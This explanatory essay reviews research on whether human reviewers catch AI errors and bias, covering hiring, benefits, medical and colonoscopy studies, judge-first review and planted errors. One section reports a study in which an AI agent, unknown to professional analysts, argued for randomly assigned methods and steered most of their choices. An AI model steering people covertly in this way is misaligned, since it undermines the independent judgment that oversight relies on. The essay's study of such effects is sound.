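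The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most. The mammogram suggestions were also wrong more often than a good product's would be, so the results don't estimate the error rate in a real clinic. But they do show that a specialist's catch rate can vary. A reviewer who can identify four-fifths of cases correctly may, after a run of good suggestions, miss most of the cases where the machine's suggestion is wrong.

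Referral should make the reviewer's job easier in one respect, because it selects cases on which the software does badly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, and the model answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly, an accuracy of 38%. The override condition is easy to meet at that accuracy, because a reviewer can improve on the model even if they correct a somewhat smaller share of its wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones.

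However, people adopted the model's errors. Compared with no help, seeing the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model answered correctly. On questions it answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and participants who saw the model's outputs adopted incorrect answers more often than not. A benefits agency that refers a doubtful application to a reviewer along with the model's doubtful score may lead the reviewer to repeat the model's mistake.

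### Deference when there is no right answer

In all of these experiments, researchers could score people against a correct answer. Much expert work has no correct answer, so the override condition doesn't apply to it. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a summary of a study by the AI developer Anthropic, describes the usual assumption that in such work the AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important decisions.

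In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to work with an AI agent on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to estimate the effect of an advisory programme and recommend whether to expand or end it. They faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know it had been assigned an option to argue for.

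Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favored the other side.

The agent influenced the final recommendation mostly indirectly, through four earlier choices. Its lean on the recommendation itself shifted the outcome by 17 points, which could be chance. But its leans on the earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who checked only whether the analyst agreed with the agent's conclusion would have missed most of this influence.

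The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed it either. Although they remembered most of their decisions accurately, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The study measures deference rather than error, because both options were defensible. Going along with a capable adviser on a close call can be reasonable. The agent was also useful. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. The study was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick's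 *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes.

The more serious problem arises when many people consult the same model. If fifty agencies each have an expert approve an analysis, and the same agent has steered every expert towards the same method, their agreement looks like fifty independent judgments. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of this false consensus and suggested that agents present the strongest case for both sides or ask for the user's view first.

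### What the reviewer knows that the software does not

People have caught machine errors in real work when they had something to check the output against. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an early example in 2020, at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software there used the county's administrative records to score the risk to a child, and call screeners used the score to help decide whether to open an investigation. A technical fault made the software miscalculate some scores. The screeners were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

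The screeners had heard the caller's allegations, which the software did not use, and could look at the family's history themselves, so they had reason to doubt a score that conflicted with that information. The study is a limited guide to current systems because the software was a fairly simple statistical tool and its fault was of a specific kind. The study also measured whether screeners followed the scores, not whether their decisions kept children safer.

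In a default judgment, a court rules for the person who sued because the other side never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that advised reviewers on whether a case met each legal requirement. Reviewers working alone did worse than the assistant on every requirement, but reviewers with the assistant generally did better than either alone. The meta-analyses would lead us to expect the opposite, that adding reviewers to a stronger AI would lower its accuracy. Reviewers followed some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and good advice improved their accuracy more than bad advice reduced it.

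A likely reason is that the reviewers could verify the advice. Whether a claim meets a specific legal requirement is a narrower question than whether a hotel review sounds fake, and a reviewer can often answer it from the case file. The benefits caseworker can likewise check the software's advice against a payslip that shows someone entered a monthly wage as a weekly one. Calling the employer would help even more, because it would add information the software never had. A caseworker who has only the software's summary and score has little basis for an override except a general feeling about the applicant or the machine.

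### Different errors cancel out

People and software can also complement each other when they have the same information, if they make different mistakes. The strongest evidence comes from medicine. In a study described in Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers compared the answers of medical professionals with those of five AI models on more than 2,100 written case descriptions with known diagnoses. They then simulated different kinds of groups by combining individual answers, using over 40,000 diagnoses in all.

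Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average. Groups that mixed people and models did better still, and the best had several of each. Adding even one AI model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, substantially improved the result. When the models failed, a person often knew the right diagnosis.

The advantage was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers. Wrong answers to such questions tend to differ, so two matching diagnoses are good evidence even if each source is unreliable. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so agreement is weaker evidence.

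Pooling can still help with yes-or-no decisions, as the benefits example shows. Suppose the software is 90% accurate and a caseworker, judging each file without seeing the score, is 80% accurate, and that their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 applications:

- both are right on 720 and both are wrong on 20;
- only the software is right on 180;
- only the caseworker is right on 80.

The caseworker and the software disagree on 260 applications. If the caseworker's decision always prevailed, the agency would get 800 decisions right, fewer than the software's 900. But if a second caseworker, also 80% accurate, settles the 260 without knowing which decision came from the software, 208 of them are right and the total rises to 928, which is better than the software alone even though each caseworker is less accurate than the software.

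The gain comes from the 80 software errors that the first caseworker exposes by disagreeing. If that caseworker sees the score first and accepts half of those errors, only 40 are exposed. The main difference between the pooled diagnoses and most of the experiments in the meta-analyses is that the Max Planck researchers combined separate answers by a rule, while a typical reviewer sees the machine's answer before settling on their own. Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgment would keep the two answers more independent.

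Real files would probably yield fewer than 28 extra right decisions, because an application that confuses the software and one caseworker is likely to confuse another. The simulated diagnoses are similarly removed from practice, since they came from written cases instead of patients and nobody had to act on them. Independent review also takes a lot of time. The first caseworker has to judge all 1,000 files and the second has to judge 260, which at six minutes a file comes to 126 hours of work, or four and a half hours for each additional right decision.

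## Whether human reviewers correct discriminatory recommendations

Organisations also use human reviewers as a safeguard against discrimination, assuming that a person will notice an unfair recommendation and correct it. The EDPS treats promoting fairness as part of what makes oversight effective. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, reports that scholars writing on oversight make the same claim, and also hope that a named person can answer for the decision and will bring empathy to it. Several recent studies have tested whether reviewers correct bias.

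### Why one file rarely shows discrimination

Suppose the benefits agency's software flags 5% of honest applicants whose payslips are in the national language and 15% of those whose payslips are in a foreign language. A caseworker reviews every flagged file and clears 40% of the honest applicants flagged in each group.

| | National-language payslips | Foreign-language payslips |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 900 | 100 |
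| Wrongly flagged by the software | 45 (5%) | 15 (15%) |
| Cleared by the caseworker | 18 | 6 |
| Still wrongly flagged | 27 (3%) | 9 (9%) |

The caseworker has spared 24 people an investigation and treated both groups alike, but an honest applicant with foreign payslips is still three times as likely to be investigated. The caseworker would have to clear 12 of the 15 wrongly flagged people in that group, instead of six, to lower its rate to 3% as well.

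The caseworker's own files could even be misleading. Three-quarters of the wrongly flagged people belong to the larger group, so the caseworker might conclude that the software treats that group worse. Finding the 5% and 15% rates requires dividing the number of people wrongly flagged in each group by the number of honest applicants in that group, and most honest applicants never reached the caseworker because the software did not flag them.

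Case-level detection means recognising an unfair decision from its own file, which works when the file contains the evidence, such as a note that treats an applicant's nationality as a reason for suspicion. Group-level detection means comparing results across many people. Hiring often requires group-level detection because an employer choosing between two good candidates can defend either choice.

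### Fair and discriminatory advice in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment on reviewers' hiring and lending decisions with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The researchers first recruited just over 500 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. This task stood in for a job. Each applicant also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew who had worked well and who had repaid.

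They then trained AI models to predict good performers from age, education, income and an "interview score" based on a questionnaire. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The fair models left both out, which lowered accuracy from about 92% to 85%. The researchers did not hold back a separate set of applicants for a final test.

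In the summer of 2023, each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a discriminatory one. Those with AI saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more of the loan.

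Despite this unusually clear warning, participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and afterwards rated the two as equally fair. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant the largest possible advantage, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Bankers with the discriminatory AI got back an average of 110 units per loan, but would have got back 120 by always following its advice.

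Even this weak influence changed the results for whole groups. Without AI, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap, while the discriminatory AI reduced Italian applicants' chances. The Centre's accounts differ on how the discriminatory AI affected the preference for women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper, reports that the preference turned into discrimination against women. According to the detailed results in the longer report, the preference shrank overall but reversed among male participants. In both accounts, the AI moved choices towards its bias, and the professionals did not prevent this.

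A shift from 50% to 55% is less than one extra choice in 12. A participant would hardly notice it, but it adds up over the thousands of choices in the experiment.

The German and Italian professionals also tended to favour applicants of their own nationality. The Germans still did so when they had the fair AI, which ignored nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that a fair AI helped people discriminate, which they had worried it might do by giving people a neutral score to adjust towards their favourites. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

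### When the reviewer sides with the employer

Reviewers who recognise that a recommendation is discriminatory may still accept it. The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven. The participants saw themselves as representing their employer, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One participant from Germany asked whether the AI should take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

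In the main experiment, 71% of the professionals said their company had a diversity policy, but most of those interviewed did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on how earlier decisions had turned out. They also believed they could judge a candidate's softer qualities better than a machine, especially in an interview, where Gaudeul and colleagues say bias can easily enter.

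Answers from thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that teaching reviewers to spot bias would not be enough if reviewers expect their employer to disapprove of an override.

### When every candidate is qualified

In the European experiment, participants could have justified some overrides by pointing to an applicant's education or income. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, removed most such reasons. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for eight high-status occupations, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper.

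For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were from one other group: Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers chose these four CVs to be about equally strong. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so a participant who was paying attention had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often most of the people picked were White.

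Participants made their first selection without AI. They then made three more with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The moderate bias either reproduced that of three real language models, which had favoured White candidates when ranking CVs, or reversed it. Under severe bias, the AI recommended only White candidates or only the others.

| AI advice | Chose a White majority, high-status jobs | Chose a White majority, low-status jobs |
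|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only the other group | 9% | 14% |

The university's summary, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), describes the choices made with neutral advice or none as equal. For low-status jobs the figures were 41% without advice and 54% with neutral advice, but this difference could be chance. When the AI was moderately biased, participants matched it closely. For high-status jobs, for example, the AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. When the AI was severely biased, participants' choices were less biased than its recommendations by 9 to 15 percentage points.

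A low opinion of the AI protected participants against some biased recommendations but not others. Among those who said its recommendations had not been important to them, severe bias that matched common stereotypes, favoring White candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, moved choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction moved them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical pattern was more obvious. If so, reviewers who watch for familiar kinds of discrimination may miss unfamiliar ones.

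Participants also took a test of how quickly they associated race with status, but their scores did not help predict their choices. Taking the test before choosing, rather than after, seemed to make choices about 13 points less stereotypical. That result is tentative because none of the individual comparisons was statistically clear.

The AI had much more influence here than in the European experiment. One likely reason is that the four serious candidates were equally good, so a participant could read every CV carefully, follow the AI and still make a defensible choice every time. Only a comparison of many selections would reveal the discrimination. The European participants also knew about the bias in advance and had money at stake, so the two experiments cannot show which difference mattered most.

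Neither task was much like a real job. Adding up numbers is unlike most work, and the European professionals complained about the choice of characteristics and the AI's coarse grades. The American participants came from an online panel, and all their candidates were men whose names and club memberships signalled their race. Nobody had to work with the person they chose or face a complaint from the person they rejected. Such pressures might make real reviewers more careful, though the interviews suggest that an employer's priorities could make them less so. However, the simulations let the researchers assign the AI's bias at random and, in the American case, make the candidates equally qualified, which an employer studying its own records cannot do.

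### Human, automated and hybrid recruiting in Denmark

Evidence from real recruitment is more favourable to human involvement. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could go through the list and then search the database themselves, or skip it and only search. They contacted an average of 23 people per vacancy.

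Kaya and Bogers measured gender fairness by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men whom they contacted, so a ratio of 1 means parity. If recruiters had contacted only the people at the top of the AI's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who did not use the list reached 0.81, and those who used it reached 0.85.

The hybrid did best overall. Among candidates whom recruiters picked from the AI's list, the part of the work that most resembles oversight, the ratio was 0.79, better than the AI alone but slightly worse than recruiters searching without it. Among candidates whom the same recruiters then found themselves, it was 0.88. They therefore reduced the AI's bias both by choosing from its list and by adding people of their own. Participants in the two experiments, by contrast, could only choose among the candidates the researchers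 gave them.

Kaya and Bogers think that seeing the AI's list first made the later searches fairer. The study can't establish this, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry or how difficult the job seemed. The AI's lists suggest that the jobs did differ. At the top of the list, the ratio was 0.71 for jobs where recruiters used it, which implies roughly 0.68 for jobs where they skipped it. The recruiters' behaviour can't explain this difference of about 0.03, since the AI made its lists beforehand, and the difference is not much smaller than the 0.04 gap between hybrid and unaided recruiting. The paper's text reports that gap as a statistically significant 0.063, but the averages in the paper differ by only 0.041.

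A ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination either. The main comparison used every available CV, whether or not the person was qualified for the job, so a vacancy for a plumber would produce a low ratio because few plumbers are women. Comparing candidates within job categories partly solves this, and women were still under-represented in about 85% of the 87 categories. In childcare, for example, they supplied 64% of the CVs but had a ratio of 0.73. Kaya and Bogers did not break these figures down by whether recruiters had used the AI, so the figures do not show whether the hybrid was fairer for comparable jobs.

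### What group-level monitoring needs

Group-level monitoring can show whether a gap comes from the software or the caseworkers. Suppose the benefits agency repairs its software, which now wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants in each group. Caseworkers then clear 40% of the wrongly flagged people with national-language payslips but only 20% of those with foreign ones. That leaves 3% of honest applicants in the first group and 4% in the second wrongly flagged. The caseworkers cause the whole difference, so an audit of the software alone would miss it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations record overrides, require reasons for them and check them for bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. Such records also let an agency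 compare its caseworkers with an algorithm, as Amsterdam did.

For each applicant, including those the software did not flag, the agency would need to store the software's output, the caseworker's decision and the applicant's group. To calculate error rates, it would also have to find out who was honest, for example by investigating a random sample from each group. Selection ratios like Jobindex's require less data because they depend only on who was chosen, not on whether the choice was right.

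Estimating the error rate for a small group requires data from a long period. If the agency had only 20 honest applicants with foreign payslips and the software wrongly flagged three of them, the observed rate would be 15%. But even if the true rate were 5%, three or more of the 20 would be wrongly flagged about 8% of the time. With 100 applicants and the same true rate, 15 wrong flags would be very unlikely.

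Information about group membership may be the hardest to obtain. In 2021 Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender and removed names and photos from its search results, so that recruiters could not take gender into account. A gender gap remained, and the changes made it harder to measure. Kaya and Bogers had to infer many people's gender from their first names, using about 600,000 profiles that stated a gender. In tests, the method assigned a gender to 94.5% of people and was almost always right when it did. But it recognised only men and women, and could misclassify people from other cultural backgrounds. First names would not help to check for discrimination against disabled people.

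An organisation can hide such information from reviewers and still give it to a separate analyst, subject to the law on sensitive data. At Jobindex, only the researcher who worked for the company had access to the dataset, with the approval of its data protection officer.

Someone also has to decide how large a gap requires action. Kaya and Bogers illustrate their results with a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, under which a ratio below 0.8 is unacceptable. The AI's list fails by that standard and the hybrid passes, but they warn that the rule may not suit Europe.

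Group-level results cannot identify the individuals affected. The benefits agency could learn from monitoring that 9% of honest applicants with foreign payslips still face an investigation, but a caseworker would have to reopen the files to find out which applicants these are.

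## Reviewers' time, skill and tools

A caseworker who can recognise a wrong score may still accept it. If the software is usually right, the caseworker finds few errors and becomes less attentive. Caseworkers also get out of practice when the software does the routine work. And rejecting a score usually takes more time and effort than accepting it.

### Attention when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues, who first studied it in visual search, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

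Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, on tasks ranging from finding a letter to screening baggage and reading medical images. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say there were none (a Hedges' g of 1.80). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The average effect may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

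A reviewer who tends to accept outputs catches fewer errors but also overturns fewer correct outputs, so they can still meet the override condition while doing little good. Suppose the benefits software is 99% accurate, and a caseworker catches 10% of its errors and overturns 0.05% of its correct scores. In 10,000 applications, the caseworker fixes 10 errors and introduces about five. Accuracy rises slightly, but the caseworker misses 90 of the 100 wrong scores.

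A recent failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked AI agents' work, which sometimes contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came in the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

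The argument that automation erodes the skill it depends on goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves operators the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

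Skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated process may no longer be skilled at controlling it, but has to take over when it is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

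Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The designer also installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet expects the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

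The benefits agency could have the same problem. A caseworker who assessed claims by hand for ten years knows what an ordinary gap in someone's payslips looks like, but one who joined after the agency adopted the software may have seen few files without a score.

### Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI after four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, colonoscopies were done with or without AI depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three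 months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures with AI. So the AI seemed to help compared with unaided work in the same months, but not compared with unaided work before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason.

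Patients were randomly assigned to have AI or not after its introduction, but they were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after it. The later patients were slightly younger and more often men. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the groups could have differed in other ways. Poland had also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

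Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on such a system become less motivated and less focused without it. Evidence from Norway fits that explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards, but their rates before and after did not differ reliably once adjusted for differences between patients.

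The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the inexperienced doctors had many months to improve, which could hide a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

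A three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided work, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The study's research team included developers of the AI system. All 19 doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced, so inexperience cannot explain the difference in results, although the editorial implies that the Polish decline was mainly among less experienced doctors.

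Reviewers of AI are more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones, because they keep working with the system. But all three studies measured how often doctors found growths, not how often they caught the AI's mistakes.

### The cost of disagreeing

Suppose a caseworker needs two minutes to accept a score but 15 to override it, because an override requires written reasons and a supervisor's signature. The caseworker has 100 files and five hours. Accepting every score takes 200 minutes, and each override adds 13, so the caseworker has time for seven overrides. If ten scores are wrong, at least three will stand even if the caseworker spots all ten.

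Requiring a signature for overrides may prevent careless ones, but it also makes acceptance easier than overriding, whatever the file contains. The agency could reduce this imbalance by also requiring written reasons for a sample of acceptances.

Disagreeing can also damage a reviewer's standing, as it could for the Polish job-centre advisers whose managers discouraged changes. Some interventions feel unkind. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people checked an AI's grading of student tests. One participant looked for answers that had wrongly received full marks, but felt bad about taking points away, because the students would have kept them if nobody had intervened.

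### Judging first: the heart-sound trial

A common proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. This should stop the answer from anchoring their thinking, and it gives them something to compare the answer with. Buçinca and colleagues found that such procedures can reduce over-reliance on AI.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested the idea on an AI that was getting worse. The trial had 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

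The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

In the first block, when the AI was working well, participants' final answers were 81% correct, which was less accurate than the AI. In the other three blocks, their final answers were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the initial answers of the group that judged before seeing the AI's recommendation. By the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, accuracy had fallen to 58%, meaning participants caught 58% of the AI's errors. Those who saw the recommendation first caught 65% and those who judged first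 caught 52%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

The early decline would have been hard to notice. A participant who got 80% of sounds right alone, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten sounds, four of the next ten and five of the third ten. But in the last block they would disagree on about eight, and people in the judge-first group had just entered their own answers before seeing the AI's.

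They seem to have doubted themselves instead. The judge-first group's initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Across both groups, agreement with the statement "I trust the system" fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues offer self-doubt as a tentative explanation, and add that the advertised 96% may have made the AI seem more reliable than it was.

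The trial took place in a laboratory, with no patient to examine and no time pressure. The AI always deteriorated in the same order and much faster than a real product probably would. The mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret, since either they or the AI's errors could have caused the poor results. The trial is still a serious setback for judge-first procedures, because they should help most when the AI fails completely.

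Recording a physician's answer before they see the AI's may be more useful to the organisation than to the physician. These initial answers stayed accurate while the AI failed, so a hospital that compared them with the AI's recommendations across many physicians would have seen disagreements increase. It could also send disagreements to someone else instead of letting the first physician give in to the AI. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers with monitoring tools may be better placed to detect malfunctions than a physician with patients waiting. They add that judging first may help physicians keep their skills, though it takes longer.

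### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

An explanation should help reviewers find the step where the AI went wrong. A caseworker can check a statement like "declared income is 600 euros below the March payslip", but not one like "similar applications often contain errors". Bainbridge pointed out that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even when another method would be more efficient.

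*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an AI agent's work. Participants missed small errors that had large effects when they were shown a long display of the agent's steps with summaries. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Faster checking helps an agency with too few caseworkers, though the extra confidence is a drawback if people are no more accurate.

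Showing reviewers how confident the AI is should help them focus on the cases that most need their attention. One participant in the grading workshops wanted to start with the tests on which the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". But reviewers get no warning when the AI is confident and wrong, and they may not make good use of the warnings they do get. The clinicians who read knee scans in Beijing could see when the AI was unsure, and its answers still misled them on those scans. All of them saw the confidence figure, so the trial could not test whether seeing it helped.

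### Planted errors

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can plant some so that reviewers encounter them more often. Airports in many countries do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener finds it, the system displays a message that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

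Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of displays. Adding displays with planted targets, each followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets they found without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, students looked for a T or an O, and planted targets raised detection from 68% to 76%.

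The benefit did not carry over to unfamiliar targets. When every planted target was the same letter, students became no better at finding the other letter. The eye tracking suggested that this was because planted targets drew their gaze towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. A benefits agency that planted only misplaced wages could therefore train its caseworkers to find misplaced wages and little else. It would have to plant misread foreign payslips too, and it could not plant errors that nobody there had thought of.

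Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. A planted wrong score looks exactly like a software failure, whereas a fake gun in a suitcase gives a screener no reason to distrust the X-ray machine. Caseworkers might start overturning correct scores. An agency that plants errors should at least tell them it does so, and track whether wrongful overrides increase.

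Feedback on ordinary cases is less clearly useful. The bank and personnel staff whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed wanted to know how their earlier decisions had turned out. But Caruso and colleagues found that the tendency to answer "nothing there" was stronger in studies that gave feedback after every case, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. They found no such link for summaries given after a batch of cases, though all the evidence on summaries came from one publication.

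### Second reviewers

A second reviewer should catch some of what the first one misses. If each misses 30% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors will get past both. But they may well miss the same ones, because both know that errors are rare and both have seen the same score. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two searchers reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. Becker and colleagues also warn that the cost could be prohibitive. In the MASAI trial, dropping most second readings of mammograms did not make screening appreciably worse.

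### Regular practice without AI

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. A simulator can't reproduce unknown faults, so emergency training should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. The Decoder reported that experts responding to the Polish colonoscopy study also called for regular practice without AI, along with training and performance monitoring.

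The Polish study gives some reason to doubt Bainbridge's proposal for regular unaided work. After they began using AI, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it. That is far more practice than most organisations would schedule, yet detection fell in those unaided examinations. The study had no comparison group that always used AI, so it cannot rule out that practice prevented a larger fall. The proposal still needs a direct trial in which only some reviewers are assigned regular unaided work.

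If a benefits agency's caseworkers assess a few files each week without seeing the AI system's score, the agency can also track how accurate they are on their own.

### What reviewers ask for

Faas and colleagues ran their workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had graded tests before. Each group had 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on 82 answers, just under 15 seconds each. Most participants regraded every answer and compared their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient because they still had to read and assess every answer. Some felt bored or useless.

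The participants then designed a better interface on paper. They wanted it to make clear that their job was to oversee the grading, not to redo it, and to show how the AI reached its marks and where it was weak. They also wanted to sort the answers to concentrate on odd ones or on students just below the pass mark. One participant who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed had a better experience than the rest of the group. All the groups wanted some contact with others, and one group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with fellow graders.

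Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test, because with it they went back to grading every one. Leaving it out may suit low-stakes marking, but it changes the oversight from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop, because a mark takes effect even if nobody looks at it. A benefits agency whose caseworkers must approve every investigation could not make the same change.

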